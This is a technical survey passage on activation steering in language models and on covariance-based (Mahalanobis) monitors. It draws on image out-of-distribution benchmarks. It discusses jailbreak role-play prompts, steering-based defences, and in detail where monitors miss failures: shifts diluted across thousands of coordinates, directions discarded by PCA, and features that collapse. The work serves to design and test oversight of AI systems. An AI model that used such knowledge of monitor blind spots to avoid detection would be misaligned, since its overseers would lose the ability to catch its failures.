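Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use second moments to clean a steering vector. If most of the examples of a concept happen to be about cooking, the mean difference contains some cooking, and steering adds it to the output. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, computes a second-moment matrix S for each class of examples, measured from the average of all the class means. For a target class t, it then forms

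A = Sₜ − r · (average of S over the other classes)

where r sets how strongly to penalize variation that the other classes share. The method keeps the top k eigenvectors of A, with k = 32 as a good default, and projects the steering vector onto them. Directions along which the target class varies more than the others survive, and the rest disappear.

To test this, Xenos and colleagues introduced a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark scored from 0 to 2, and drew about 90% of the training examples from a single topic. The vector without the projection then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. With the projection, the similarity was 0.071 and the score was 0.543, close to the 0.583 they got by explicitly deleting the topic direction.

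In the full benchmark, the method beat every other activation-steering method on three models and four kinds of task. It led by 48% to 70% on AxBench, and 23 human raters ranked the five methods they saw in the same order as the automated judge. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better on AxBench, scoring 0.97 on Llama-3.1-8B against 0.78 for the steering method.

A monitor may need the directions that this projection discards, though this is an inference, since Xenos and colleagues did not test monitoring. Suppose that the target class has a variance of 4 along a topic direction and 1 along a concept direction, while the other classes average 4 and 0.1. With r = 1, the differences are 0 and 0.9, so the method keeps the concept direction and can drop the topic direction. An activation 10 units from the mean along the topic direction is five standard deviations out, which adds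 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance in the full space but nothing in a filtered subspace without that direction.

The filter is an advantage for a monitor that looks for one named concept, such as flattery. In the planted-topic test, a score based on the unfiltered vector would have measured mostly topic and raised false alarms whenever users talked about it. But the filter is a serious limitation for a monitor that should catch unforeseen failures, because Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates per activation and a 32-dimensional subspace leaves out almost all of the directions in which such a failure might appear. Restoring those directions would also restore the false alarms from harmless changes of topic. The developer could store the class matrices and compute both a filtered and an unfiltered score from them, but would still have to test whether either works. In their ethics statement,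 Xenos and colleagues mention monitoring as a possible use and add that its reliability "requires separate evaluation".

### A floor along one direction

Activation capping provides more direct evidence because Lu and colleagues measured how position along their Assistant Axis relates to later behavior. The intervention is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's projection onto it, and τ is the floor. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v. If the projection is 8, the minimum is zero and nothing changes.

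Capping activations at several middle-to-late layers at once reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts. These prompts tell the model to play a character who is likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor by trying many settings on the same tests, so the reduction might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

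The monitoring experiment used two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played one of 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, the user asked for something harmful, such as advice on running a ransomware attack. The projection in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second (r between 0.39 and 0.52), with fewer harmful answers when the projection was nearer the Assistant end. The projection gives an early warning because it is measured before the harmful request, but it accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variance in the harmful-answer rate. The second turn was always a harmful request, so the experiment cannot provide a false positive rate for ordinary conversations.

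The correlation is modest partly because distance from the Assistant doesn't identify which persona the model has adopted. The "angel" and "demon" roles lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. A steering method can treat the two alike because moving an angel toward the Assistant does little damage, but a monitor that does so must flag both or neither.

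The projection also depends heavily on what the user has just written. Lu and colleagues predicted it from a text embedding of the latest user message alone and accounted for 53% to 77% of its variance. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the Assistant end, while conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature moved them away. An alarm on this axis would therefore often fire when users were distressed or asked about the model's nature, even in conversations where the model was answering well.

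The floor would make a poor alarm threshold for the calibration data as well as for ordinary responses. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of projections in 912,000 default and role-play responses to innocuous questions, for instance about people who take credit for others' work. By the usual definition, a quarter of these responses fall below the floor, so an alarm there would fire on 250 of every 1,000, while most monitors are meant to fire on closer to 10.

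The true share might be even higher. Lu and colleagues also report that the average default response lies near the 25th percentile. This is odd because default responses define the high end of the axis and should lie above most role-play. If Lu and colleagues counted percentiles down from the high end, the alarm would fire on three quarters of the calibration responses.

A floor at the 25th percentile gave a better balance between preventing harm and preserving capabilities than one at the 1st percentile, which is where someone designing an alarm might start. Steering and monitoring call for different thresholds because their mistakes have different consequences. A needless push toward the Assistant usually leaves the answer usable, so pushing often is worthwhile, but a needless alarm takes up a reviewer's time or blocks a legitimate user. The developer can use the same axis for both, but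 has to choose the alarm threshold separately, using ordinary conversations.

### Learned boundaries and support gates

Other methods learn the boundary of the acceptable region from labeled examples. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, train small neural networks on activations from safe and unsafe responses. Each network computes a number b(h), which should be positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. The same function serves as the classifier and as the limit for steering. If b(h) is negative, the method looks for the smallest change to u, the step from the previous token's activation to the current one, that satisfies

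∇b(h)ᵀu + αb(h) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b(h) is the direction in which the safety score rises fastest, and α sets the steering strength. This condition comes from control theory, where engineers use it to keep robots and other moving systems within safe limits. Its guarantee holds only if b captures what the developer means by "safe". In tests on four model families and ten kinds of attack, Tran and colleagues substantially reduced the attacks' success while preserving performance on general-knowledge and mathematics benchmarks.

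This method includes a classifier, but its steering threshold isn't suitable for monitoring as it stands, because the method checks each token and a monitor usually has to classify a whole response. Suppose b(h) is negative by mistake on 1% of the tokens in harmless text. If the mistakes were independent, a 500-token response would contain at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Real mistakes cluster, so the actual probability would be lower, but an alarm on any negative token would probably still fire far too often. In steering, the same mistakes would cause a few small, unnecessary corrections, which might leave the text nearly unchanged. Single tokens are even less reliable for monitoring because Tran and colleagues' training labels mark every token of an unsafe response as unsafe, including harmless opening words. A monitor could average b(h) over the response and set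 a new threshold for the average.

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, use detection to decide when not to steer. They observed that several methods fitted on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, made models more truthful there but worse at mathematics and general knowledge. Their method, COBRAS, matches undesired examples to desired ones and gives each example a weight. The weights help determine the steering direction and are also used to compute a "support" score for each new prompt. This score is the product of the prompt's closeness to the weighted undesired examples and its closeness to the weighted desired ones. A low score means the examples provide little basis for steering that prompt.

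The method ranks the new prompt against a reference set of familiar prompts. If r is the share of the reference set with better support, the steering strength is multiplied by

g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p))

With p set to 0.9, a prompt at the 80th percentile gets full steering, one at the 95th gets half, and one beyond every reference prompt gets none. On LLaMA3.1-8B, COBRAS raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 43.0% to 68.1%, while mathematics and general-knowledge scores stayed close to the unsteered model's.

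Dalili and colleagues also built a simpler gate from the distances to the nearest undesired examples, and attached it to four steering methods. The gate kept all four methods' mathematics and general-knowledge scores near the unsteered level, but lowered their TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points. A detector of unfamiliar prompts therefore seems able to help a steering method without being tied to how that method steers.

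COBRAS clearly uses one fit for both steering and detection, and Dalili and colleagues evaluate how well its support score separates familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones. But unfamiliar prompts can be harmless. The gate works best when it shuts off steering on harmless mathematics questions, and an alarm using the same score would flag all of those questions. The fit also uses individual examples rather than a covariance matrix.

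### Detecting directions and controlling directions

Reusing statistics would be easier if the directions that best reveal a behavior were also the directions that best control it. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, provide some of the best evidence that they can be. Their method, the recursive feature machine (RFM), trains a predictor f on labeled activations and then measures which directions most affect its predictions. It stores the result in a matrix

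M = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

and trains the predictor again, with distances between activations x and z measured as √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)). This has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance, with M in place of Σ⁻¹. The difference is that Σ⁻¹ gives weight to directions in which the reference examples rarely vary, while M gives weight to directions that matter for the label. The top eigenvector of M, the single most influential direction, becomes the steering vector. One matrix therefore shapes the detector and supplies the steering direction.

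Beaglehole and colleagues then combine the predictors from all layers into one detector. These are F1 scores on four benchmarks, with Llama-3.1-8B for HaluEval and Llama-3.3-70B for the others:

| Benchmark | Best detector using an RFM | Linear regression, all layers | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (hallucination) | 0.939 | 0.931 | 0.661 |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.127 |
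| ToxicChat (toxicity) | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.544 |
| TruthGen (untruthful answers) | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.899 |

The activation-based detectors do well, but RFMs do little better than plain linear regression. The detectors also lose accuracy when the kind of failure changes. Beaglehole and colleagues learned directions from hallucinated answers to questions, then reused them on a more general hallucination task, where the best F1 was 0.721.

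The methods differed more clearly in steering. The researchers asked models to restate a Python program and steered them toward writing it in JavaScript. RFM vectors got the best ratings from GPT-4o, and vectors from principal component analysis produced no valid translations. Of 15 top-rated programs the researchers checked by hand, 14 ran and passed at least five test cases, and the other needed one extra brace removed. For translation between human languages, all the methods had similar ratings.

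However, the detection and steering results mostly concern different concepts. The detection scores are for hallucination, harm, toxicity and untruthfulness, while the steering scores are mainly for translation and star ratings in product reviews. Beaglehole and colleagues give examples of steering toward hallucination and harmful content, but these do not establish that the best detector of harmful content is also the best way to control it.

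They are surprised that the directions coincide as often as they do. English and Chinese are trivial to tell apart because their scripts differ, but there is no obvious reason why a direction that separates the two should also turn one into the other.

The mean difference between activations with and without a behavior can point in a different direction from the best linear detector. Suppose the two groups have means of (3, 1) and (0, 0), and both have variances of 9 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second, with no covariance. The mean difference is v = (3, 1), which lies mostly along the first coordinate. If the groups are Gaussian, the best linear detector uses Σ⁻¹v = (0.33, 4), which lies almost entirely along the second coordinate because the first is much noisier. The two directions are 67 degrees apart. A detector along v has an AUROC of 0.78, while one along Σ⁻¹v has an AUROC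 of 0.94.

Suppose someone steers an activation at (0, 0) along the detecting direction until the detector's score equals that of the mean at (3, 1). This takes a shift of only (0.10, 1.24). The detector reports the behavior, but the first coordinate has barely moved. If later layers use the first coordinate to determine the output, the output will hardly change. Adding v would change both the detector's score and the output.

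Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, found a gap of this kind in a real model. They studied models that call outside tools, such as a code interpreter, more often than necessary. They prompted each model to start every step with a heading naming the kind of action it would take next, such as reasoning or running code. They subtracted the mean activation at tool headings from the mean at reasoning headings, and added the resulting vector whenever the model was about to write a heading. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average number of tool calls fell from 1.93 to 0.35, and its accuracy from 51.0% to 48.3%.

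On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the activations at tool headings were nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, so projecting onto it would have detected tool use poorly. A probe trained on the same headings distinguished code from reasoning with a validation AUROC of 1.000. But when Chen and colleagues steered with the probe's direction, the model still made 1.235 tool calls per problem, compared with 0.235 when they steered with the mean difference. Dividing the mean difference by each coordinate's spread, a simplified version of the Σ⁻¹ rescaling that helps a detector, didn't improve control.

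An AUROC of 1.000 may make the probe's direction less informative about how to steer the model. The activations of a 70-billion-parameter model have thousands of coordinates, so many directions could probably separate two kinds of heading perfectly. Training picks the one that best fits the labels, with no information about which one later layers use. The result comes from one model and one narrow decision, and Chen and colleagues suspect that tools are a special case because the model learns about them only from the prompt. It still rules out the general claim that the most accurate detector gives the best steering vector.

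This is also relevant to Barrier Steering, because its corrections follow the gradient of its own classifier. The method reduces successful attacks, which suggests that the directions that detect the behavior and those that control it overlap enough for that purpose. A developer who uses the method for another behavior would have to check the overlap again.

### One covariance matrix tested in both uses

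None of these nine papers' main experiments fit one covariance matrix and test it both as a steering region and as a monitor for failures absent from the fitting data. Vogels and colleagues use a suitable matrix and a distance cutoff, but evaluate only the steering. Dalili and colleagues evaluate one fit for both steering and monitoring, but it doesn't use a covariance matrix. Beaglehole and colleagues use one matrix for both, but learn it from labeled examples of the behavior they want to detect.

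The missing experiment looks fairly easy to run. A researcher could fit In-Distribution Steering to examples of one behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, and record each activation's distance before steering changes it. The test would have to use a different kind of failure, such as the false report of a completed task that Feng and colleagues describe. It would also need two sets of harmless prompts, one on which the model already behaves as wanted and one on which it needs steering, because the false positive rate could be much higher on the second.

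The alarms would need careful grading, because steering can prevent the failure that the monitor is supposed to catch. If the activation was far outside the region before the edit but the steered answer was fine, the alarm was correct for the unsteered model but a false alarm for the answer the user received. Researchers could count these cases separately by running each prompt with and without steering.

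## Image-classifier benchmarks: when covariance distance detects unfamiliar inputs

Since 2018, researchers have used covariance distance to detect unfamiliar images on dozens of networks. They don't steer these networks, so their experiments cover only monitoring. The distance is among the best detectors available on some networks, but on others it misses more than half of the unfamiliar images, for reasons that could also affect a monitor built from a steering region.

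### The standard experiment

The usual test starts with a trained classifier, often one that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. For each training image, a researcher records the features, meaning the activation at the last layer before the class scores. They compute a mean μ_c for each class c, subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. An image with features z then gets the score

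s(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The researcher scores new images of the familiar classes and images from other datasets, such as close-ups of textures, and checks whether the second group scores higher.

Most of these papers set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then report the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. They call this share the false positive rate because they treat "familiar" as the positive class. For a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs, this share is the miss rate (one minus recall) at a false positive rate of 5%.

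Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They started from the fact that if each class is Gaussian and all classes have the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the form that an ordinary classifier computes. This makes it reasonable to try treating a trained classifier's features as Gaussian, though it doesn't prove that they are. Assigning each image to its nearest class mean was also about as accurate as the classifier itself.

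The distance alone was only a moderate detector in their tests. The familiar images were small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the unfamiliar ones were photographs of house numbers. The distance detected 54.5% of the unfamiliar images while wrongly flagging 5% of the familiar ones, compared with 32.5% for the classifier's own confidence at the same false-positive rate. Two additions raised the detection rate to 96.4%. One shifts each pixel slightly toward the nearest class before measuring the distance, a step that has no simple equivalent for text. The other combines distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation data.

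Later researchers mostly dropped the additions and made the tests harder. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes the field's move to using only last-layer features. Newer detectors often keep the class means and shared covariance and change only the score. *MahaVar* (2026), for example, uses a score that depends on how much an image's distances to the class means vary.

A steering region usually has one mean rather than one per class, which can make unfamiliar inputs much harder to detect. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. When the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 were familiar and the similar-looking images of CIFAR-10 were not, class means gave an AUROC of 0.749. A single mean and covariance for all the familiar images gave 0.529, barely better than chance. With the datasets swapped,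 so that only ten classes were familiar, the figures were 0.885 and 0.838. One ellipsoid around 100 clusters contains a lot of empty space where unfamiliar images can land. A reference set that mixes coding help, small talk and medical questions may have the same problem.

### Thousands of coordinates can hide one shift

Ren and colleagues used a simulation to explain why the Mahalanobis distance often misses unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones. They generated two familiar classes of points with 1,024 coordinates each. The class means were −1 and +1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the rest, and every coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.25 within each class. The unfamiliar points had means of −3 and +3 in the first coordinate, eight standard deviations from the nearest familiar mean, and matched the familiar points in all other coordinates. The first coordinate alone separates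 familiar from unfamiliar points almost perfectly, yet the distance had an AUROC of only 0.831.

The other 1,023 coordinates cause the overlap. A familiar point's squared distance averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 1,024), or about 45. For unfamiliar points, the shift raises the average by 8² = 64, and the standard deviation is 48. That gap is not much larger than the random variation in either group. Treating both sets of distances as Gaussian gives an AUROC of Φ(64/√(45² + 48²)) = Φ(0.97) = 0.83, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This matches the simulation.

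A monitor with a low FPR does even worse. At 1%, the threshold in 1,024 dimensions is 1,132, and only about 18% of these unfamiliar points exceed it. The same calculation gives the size of shift that a monitor would catch half the time, if the shift lies along one direction that nobody knows in advance:

| Number of coordinates | Threshold on squared distance at 1% FPR | Shift caught half the time, in standard deviations |
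|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30.6 | 4.1 |
| 256 | 312 | 7.5 |
| 1,024 | 1,132 | 10.4 |
| 4,096 | 4,310 | 14.6 |

The required shift grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of coordinates. Someone who knew the direction of the shift could detect one as small as 2.3 standard deviations by measuring position along that direction alone. These figures assume Gaussian activations and an exactly known covariance matrix, so a real monitor would probably need larger shifts.

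Measuring distance along only a few directions, as In-Distribution Steering does, makes smaller shifts detectable only if they lie along the directions that remain. Suppose a developer keeps 15 of 4,096 directions and the shift points in a random direction, with every coordinate measured in its own standard deviations. Typically only √(15/4,096), or 6%, of the shift's length lies within the 15. The full shift would then have to be about 67 standard deviations long for the monitor to detect it half the time, compared with 14.6 if the developer had kept all 4,096.

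Ren and colleagues propose a different repair, the relative Mahalanobis distance. They fit a second, "background" Gaussian to all the training features without using the class labels, and subtract its squared distance from the squared distance to each class:

relative distance to c = (squared distance to c) − (squared distance to the background)

In coordinates where the classes don't differ, the two terms nearly cancel, which removes most of the noise. In the simulation's first coordinate, the background is much wider than either class because it covers both. The shift adds 64 to the first term but brings the second to only about 8, leaving a difference of about 56. The AUROC rose to 1.00.

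The gains on real data were smaller but still substantial. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, AUROC rose from 0.750 to 0.811. Ren and colleagues also tested text, using the language model BERT to detect requests that a virtual assistant doesn't support. The relative distance raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After they fine-tuned BERT to classify the supported requests, the relative distance no longer helped, scoring 0.976 against 0.979 for the ordinary distance. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the variation that doesn't separate the classes.

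Because of this cancellation, a monitor meant to catch unforeseen failures can miss some of them. If the shift of eight standard deviations were in the simulation's second coordinate, it would add 64 to both terms and disappear from the difference. The relative distance therefore works when unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones along the directions that separate the familiar classes from each other.

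It also can't use a typical steering region alone, because the region has only one mean and one covariance. The class and the background are then identical, so every activation scores zero. The developer would need a second set of statistics, perhaps from a broad sample of ordinary text.

### Feature length and the Gaussian assumption

Networks that classify about equally well can differ widely at detecting unfamiliar images. Müller and Hein compared two transformers on NINCO, a set of unfamiliar images filtered to exclude anything in an ImageNet class. SwinV2-B, with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, missed 58.2% of the unfamiliar images, while a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy missed 31.3%.

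They trace much of the gap to the lengths of the feature vectors. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from one Gaussian have nearly the same length, because their squared length concentrates around the sum of the variances plus ‖μ‖². The second network's features behave roughly this way, but SwinV2-B's lengths vary far more, both between and within classes, so one shared covariance matrix fits many of the classes poorly.

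For SwinV2-B, short feature vectors got small distances whether or not the image was familiar. An image of a single color tends to produce weak activations and therefore a short feature vector, so the detector often accepts it as familiar. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images and counted a test as failed if the detector missed at least 10% of the images in it. The distance-based detector failed 10 of the tests on SwinV2-B and 14 on another transformer.

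The repair, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before fitting the means and the covariance, and does the same to each new image's feature vector. SwinV2-B's miss rate on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, matching the other network's rate without the repair. The two networks that had failed many of the synthetic tests now passed all 17. Across 44 networks and five unfamiliar datasets, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the networks improved. Two of the three exceptions were trained with a recipe that already produces features of consistent length.

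The normalized distance also spread the false alarms more evenly. At a false-positive rate of 5% on SwinV2-B, the original distance flagged familiar images from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and the normalized distance flagged them from 728. The overall rate doesn't show how unevenly false alarms fall across different kinds of acceptable input, which would matter if the classes were groups of users or topics.

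As with the conceptor score, dividing activations by their length hides those that are unusual only in size. Normalization also makes it harder to share statistics between steering and monitoring, because a developer can't compute the mean and covariance of normalized activations from those of the originals and needs the individual activations again. A steering method that works in the original coordinates would need separate statistics.

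### Results depend on the network

Even with normalization, the distance is more reliable on some networks than on others. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) tested many pretrained image networks and found that detection performance changed substantially with the pretraining data and with fine-tuning. Classification accuracy was a poor guide to detection performance, since networks whose accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points often had similar miss rates.

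They also tested which directions help detect unfamiliar images by computing the distance from only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance ones. The number of directions needed ranged from a few to most of them, depending on the network. One vision transformer did best with mainly the low-variance directions. Ren and colleagues had found the reverse on CIFAR-100, where the 120 highest-variance directions separated familiar from unfamiliar images and the rest mostly added noise. A developer therefore can't assume that the directions PCA keeps for steering are the ones a monitor needs.

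Janiak and colleagues tried to predict the detector's performance without using unfamiliar images, by combining two measurements of the familiar features. The local intrinsic dimensionality, m, estimates how many directions an image's nearest neighbors spread out in. The spectral slope, s, describes how quickly the variances within classes fall from largest to smallest. Networks with a lower m|s| tended to have a lower miss rate.

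They also used the product m|s| to choose how strongly to normalize the features. Their method replaces each feature vector z with z/‖z‖^β, so β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 gives them all a length of 1. The best β varied widely between networks and between unfamiliar datasets, and was sometimes negative. On 12 networks fine-tuned on ImageNet, the average miss rate was 37.2% without normalization, 36.0% with β = 1 and 35.3% with β chosen from m|s|. Using m|s| is helpful because it requires only familiar data, but it improves detection only slightly. The familiar features give only a rough estimate of the best β because it depends partly on the unfamiliar ones.

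### Differences the features leave out

A better score can't detect unfamiliar images if the network maps them to the same features as familiar ones. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that this is a particular risk for classifiers trained on one kind of image, such as microscope slides of tissue. Every training image is a slide, so information that distinguishes slides from other images doesn't help the network tell one tissue from another, and training doesn't encourage the network to preserve it.

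The extreme case is a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights to separate two classes that differ along one direction. The best solution sets the weights in every other direction to zero. An unfamiliar input that differs from a familiar one only in those other directions therefore produces exactly the same features. The two inputs have equal distances whatever the covariance matrix, so changing the shrinkage constant λ can't separate them.

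Real networks usually collapse only partly. Yang and colleagues describe features that lie mostly in a "class subspace", which is spanned by the directions that separate the classes and has at most one fewer dimension than there are classes. They prove a bound on how much the distribution of nearest-neighbor distances can differ between familiar and unfamiliar images. The bound is small if the two groups look similar inside the subspace and both vary little outside it. A related argument applies to the Mahalanobis distance. With shrinkage, the part of a feature vector outside the subspace adds at most its squared length divided by λ, so it adds little when that length is small.

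Reducing λ could help in a partial collapse if unfamiliar features vary more than familiar ones outside the subspace. Suppose that familiar features have a standard deviation of 0.001 along some direction outside the subspace. If unfamiliar features vary by the same amount, no value of λ will separate the two. But an unfamiliar image that deviates by 0.01 is ten standard deviations out. It adds 100 to the squared distance without shrinkage and only 0.01 with λ = 0.01. Reducing λ would make this difference easier to detect, but a developer would need a very accurate covariance matrix to use it.

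The experiments suggest that some information survives. In the six most collapsed of eight datasets, unfamiliar images had more energy outside the class subspace than familiar ones in 28 of 30 tests. Yang and colleagues therefore don't rule out that some scoring rule could recover the signal. The claim that no distance or shrinkage setting can recover it holds only when the features coincide.

Their repair changes the training instead of the score. While the classifier learns its labels, it also learns to predict features from DINOv2, a network trained on varied images without labels, after removing the part of those features that separates the classes. This table gives the share of familiar images that the Mahalanobis distance flagged when the threshold caught 95% of the unfamiliar ones, averaged over the eight datasets:

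| Network | Images from other domains | Unseen classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, with the extra training | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, not fine-tuned | 1.1% | 81.2% |

Fine-tuning DINOv2 on a narrow dataset made it much worse at detecting images from other domains and somewhat better at detecting new classes in the same domain. No row of the table has good results in both columns. The improvement on new classes fits the CIFAR-100 results, where fine-tuning a vision transformer raised the ordinary distance's AUROC from 0.672 to 0.944, because telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images also depends on fine distinctions between classes. Fine-tuning seems to sharpen the differences that the labels depend on and weaken the others.

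### The wrong-question argument

Li and colleagues think that failures like these can't be fixed one at a time. A distance score doesn't measure whether an input came from another source, and a network trained only to separate its own classes need not encode the source.

Their clearest case is a small network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it does with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlap its features for cats. Fur, ears and four legs are enough to rule out airplanes and trucks, so training never required the network to learn what separates a cat from a dog. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537.

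To measure this problem in larger networks, they trained an "oracle" for each unfamiliar dataset. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on labeled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector wouldn't have. They tested it on new images from both groups, using four networks trained on ImageNet. On the harder datasets, even the oracle confused some familiar and unfamiliar images. They attribute its remaining error to indistinguishable features, and regard that error as a lower limit for any detector that uses the same features. This limit falls slowly as networks grow. For a very large version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, it was still more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a dataset whose classes are similar to ImageNet's but absent from it.

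The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, and much of this second gap comes from irrelevant features. The network had encoded the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but the distance also counted directions unrelated to that difference. Li and colleagues ran PCA on the familiar and unfamiliar features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, choosing the number that gave the highest AUROC. This raised the distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the vision transformers.

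They chose the directions by checking which ones best detected the unfamiliar inputs in the test set. On one vision transformer, the 32 components that best detected ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting textures and photographs of wild species. A developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will be can't choose directions this way.

They also give a statistical reason why a better description of the reference set needn't make a better detector. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x came from elsewhere depend on p(x | elsewhere) / p(x | reference), and the reference set supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar values have a mean of 0, unfamiliar values have a mean of 2, and both have a variance of 1. Distance from the true mean of the familiar values, 0, gives an AUROC of 0.86. Distance from a wrong mean far to the left gives 0.92, because it ranks values by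 how far right they lie, and the unfamiliar values are on the right. This worse model of the familiar data detects better only because the wrong mean happens to be on the side away from the unfamiliar values.

The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues gradually blended the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's ImageNet features with the identity matrix, which is a form of shrinkage. The fit to familiar images got worse at every step, and detection of ImageNet-OOD got better. ImageNet has more than a million training images, so poor estimates of the small variances are unlikely to fully explain the improvement. This one comparison doesn't establish a general rule, since Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance beat plain Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10. But it does show that a developer can't choose a monitor's λ by how well the resulting Gaussian fits the reference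 set.

### How well the repairs answer it

The relative Mahalanobis distance partly answers the Bayes' rule objection, because its background Gaussian stands in for the missing numerator. But that Gaussian is fitted to the same familiar images, so it contains no information about unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues found that the relative distance improved detection for ResNets on ImageNet-OOD but barely changed or worsened it for vision transformers. Janiak and colleagues averaged results over 12 networks and found the same miss rate, 37.2%, for the ordinary and relative distances. The relative distance seems to help mainly when a network's features vary a lot in ways unrelated to its classes, as BERT's did before fine-tuning.

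Mahalanobis++ is better evidence against the pessimistic view. Li and colleagues didn't test it, and it reduced misses on 41 of 44 networks without using any unfamiliar images. Part of the distance's error therefore came from a poorly fitting Gaussian, which a developer can correct using only the reference set. The average miss rate was still 34.9% after this correction, and the other two problems could explain many of the remaining misses.

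The oracle's error is also only an estimate of the lowest achievable error, because the oracle is linear. If the familiar features formed a ball and the unfamiliar ones formed a shell around it, no flat boundary would separate the two groups, but distance from the center would separate them perfectly. A linear oracle's error would then suggest that the features were indistinguishable, even though a simple covariance score would work. Real features probably don't look like this often, and the published plots clearly show the cat and dog features overlapping.

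Its larger limitation is that it uses only the last layer. A network may lose the difference between cats and dogs there but still represent it in earlier layers. Several newer methods therefore use multiple layers. *X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) blends features from several layers of a transformer using calculated weights and measures the distance in the blend. *MM++* (2026) normalizes features from several layers and computes one joint distance.

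But using more layers means choosing between more directions, which brings back the irrelevant-features problem. The useful layers, like the useful PCA components, depend on the unfamiliar data. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested the older approach of scoring each layer separately and learning how to weight the scores. They learned the weights from one unfamiliar dataset at a time. Shallow layers got most of the weight for one medical task, intermediate layers for another and deep layers for ImageNet. Even two sets of unfamiliar images that resembled ImageNet produced different weights.

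Krumpl and colleagues try to avoid the choice with a method called PRISM. It scales each layer's features to length 1, joins them into one long vector and uses PCA to find the main directions of variation in the familiar images. The score is the Mahalanobis distance within those directions multiplied by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them. With one fixed configuration, PRISM had the best average AUROC in their comparison across natural, medical and industrial images. So a detector can perform reasonably well across many kinds of unfamiliar input without examples of any, though a detector tuned to one kind could still beat it on that kind.

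PRISM's second quantity is worth borrowing for a monitor built on In-Distribution Steering, whose distance ignores every direction that PCA drops. The squared length outside the kept directions is

‖h − μ‖² − ‖u‖²

where u is the projection of h − μ onto those directions. It takes one subtraction once the steering method has computed u. In images, at least, this leftover carries useful information. A developer would probably do better to give it its own threshold than to multiply it by the distance, because a product is small whenever either factor is.

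### From images to language models

The dilution arithmetic applies to any Gaussian with the same number of coordinates, whether it describes photographs or sentences. The last row of the table above therefore applies to a monitor on a model with 4,096 coordinates per activation, unless its designer knows something about which directions matter. Reusing one model's settings on another is also risky. Two image networks with similar accuracy can miss 58% and 31% of the same images, so a false positive rate or recall measured on one language model is weak evidence of the rate on another.

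The findings on feature collapse are harder to apply to language models. An image classifier only has to output a label, so training can discard everything else. A language model has to predict the next word in all kinds of text, and encoding the language, topic, tone and much more helps it do that. The airplane, cat and truck network is therefore an extreme case, and a general-purpose language model is less likely to lose a difference between inputs entirely. The irrelevant-features problem could be worse in a language model, though, because a harmless change of topic or tone also moves the activation. A model fine-tuned for one narrow task may be closer to the image classifiers, as the DINOv2 results suggest, but someone would have to measure this.

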